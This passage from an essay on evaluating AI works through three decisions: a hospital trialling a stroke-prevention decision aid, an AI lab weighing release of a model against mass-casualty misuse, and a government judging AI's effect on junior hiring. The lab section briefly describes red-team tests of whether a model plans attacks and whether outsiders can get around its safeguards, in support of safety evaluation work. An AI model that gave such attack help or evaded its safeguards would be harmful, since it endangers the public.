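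4. **Who could act on the answer?** If the only people who could act are outside the organisation, they should probably help to design the test and pay for it.
5. **Will the result arrive before a new version replaces the tool?** If not, look for a quicker measure, or ask whether the result would still apply to the next version.

### A hospital buying a decision aid

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI aid that reads patients' records and recommends a blood-thinning drug for people at risk of a stroke. The hospital can buy the aid for three years, try it on half the wards or reject it. The seller claims that more patients who need the drug will get it and fewer will have strokes as a result.

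The first half of the claim could be false even if the aid's recommendations are excellent, because doctors may ignore them. The hospital therefore needs a user study. It could give the aid to randomly chosen wards first and compare prescriptions over three months. Staub and colleagues advise measuring what doctors do rather than what they say they plan to do, since people may take less care over a plan they can still revise.

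The second half could fail at the outcome level, but the hospital probably can't test it. As the AI Consult trial showed, even 9,000 patients can be too few when the outcome is rare. The hospital has to rely on earlier trials of the drug and assume the extra patients are similar to the people in those trials.

Suppose the aid leads doctors to treat 100 more patients, of whom 80 need the drug. In earlier trials, the drug prevented two strokes a year for every 100 people who needed it, and caused one serious bleed for every 100 people who took it. The hospital can therefore expect the drug to prevent 1.6 strokes a year and cause one serious bleed. But if the 80 patients have half the stroke risk of those in the trials, and the drug prevents the same share of their strokes, it would prevent only 0.8 a year. The user study would give the same results in both cases, so a specialist should review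 the extra patients' records before the hospital signs.

The hospital can act on all of this itself, and three months is short enough to get the result before most updates. If the study goes well and the extra patients treated resemble those in the drug trials, the hospital can conclude that this version of the aid led its doctors to treat more of the right patients, which will probably prevent some strokes. The study would not show that strokes have fallen, that the aid would work as well with different doctors at another hospital, or that next year's version will be as good.

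### A laboratory deciding whether to release a model

An AI company has trained a more capable model and must decide whether to hold it back, offer it through its own servers or let anyone download it. The decision rests partly on the claim that release won't give people substantial help with a mass-casualty attack.

Tests of the model come first because a bad result could settle the decision. If the model readily plans the hardest steps of an attack and nothing in the product stops it, the company has enough reason to wait, even without knowing how many people would misuse the model.

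A good result is less decisive, because the claim could still be false at the user level. The company therefore also needs a study of novices with and without the model, and a serious attempt by outsiders to get around the finished product's safeguards. If the study has 50 people in each group and the model raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, the difference would fail to reach statistical significance about 70% of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak reassurance.

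The company can't observe effects on society before release. Even its lower-level tests may mislead, since the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that such tests often fail to predict real-world performance. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the report in attributing this to inflated test results and test conditions that differ from the real world.

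Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that can be corrected later. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the model, nobody can recall the copies or be sure that users will keep the safeguards. A company should therefore have much stronger evidence of safety before offering a model for download than before a limited release to known customers.

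The next model may be only months away, so time is short, but some findings will carry over to it. If this model gives novices dangerous help, a more capable successor with the same safeguards probably will too, but if it doesn't, the company has learned little about the successor.

If the results are good, the company can conclude that skilled testers, with a stated amount of time and access, got no substantial help from the model with these attacks. As far as this risk is concerned, that can justify a release the company can reverse. The results don't show that the model is safe in general, that it will stay safe once people add their own tools, or that its wide use will be good for society.

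### A government judging the effect on entry-level jobs

Suppose a government notices that companies are hiring fewer young people and suspects that AI is the cause. It is considering whether to pay employers to take on trainees, change what colleges teach or discourage firms from replacing junior staff with AI. The claim to test is that AI has reduced the number of entry-level jobs in the country.

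Only a test at the level of the whole labor market can establish how AI affects the total number of juniors hired. Even if a model can do most of a junior accountant's tasks, junior accountants work faster with it, and firms that adopt it hire fewer of them, other employers may hire more. Comparing firms that adopt AI with those that don't can even give the wrong sign for the overall effect. Suppose 100 firms adopt AI and another 100 don't, and each group used to hire 1,000 juniors a year. The adopters win customers from the others and now hire 1,100, while the others hire 700. Junior hiring has risen by 10% among adopters but fallen from 2,000 to 1,800 overall.

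The government therefore needs evidence about whole labour markets, for instance from places or occupations that adopted AI at different times. Gathering it and ruling out other causes, such as interest rates, could take years. Individual tools may be replaced in that time, but this matters less here because the claim is about AI as a whole. The more serious problem is that the young people may miss their first years of work experience while researchers wait for data.

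It helps to ask which options depend on the claim. If too few young people can find a first job, paying employers to train them may be worthwhile whatever the cause, but discouraging firms from using AI makes sense only if AI is responsible. The government can therefore begin by paying for training and hold back on discouraging AI use.

A ministry can test its own response to AI, even though it can't take AI away from half the country. It can offer a training subsidy in randomly chosen areas for two years and count jobs among everyone there, including people who were not eligible. It can also start recording entry-level vacancies and firms' use of AI by occupation, so that later researchers have a baseline.

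If total hiring rises in the subsidised areas compared with the others, and the jobs did not simply move from neighbouring areas, the government can conclude that the subsidy created jobs. That result would not show that AI had destroyed any. A fall in hiring as AI use spread would not be enough to show this either. A steady national total would not rule out job losses from AI, since growth elsewhere in the economy could have offset them.
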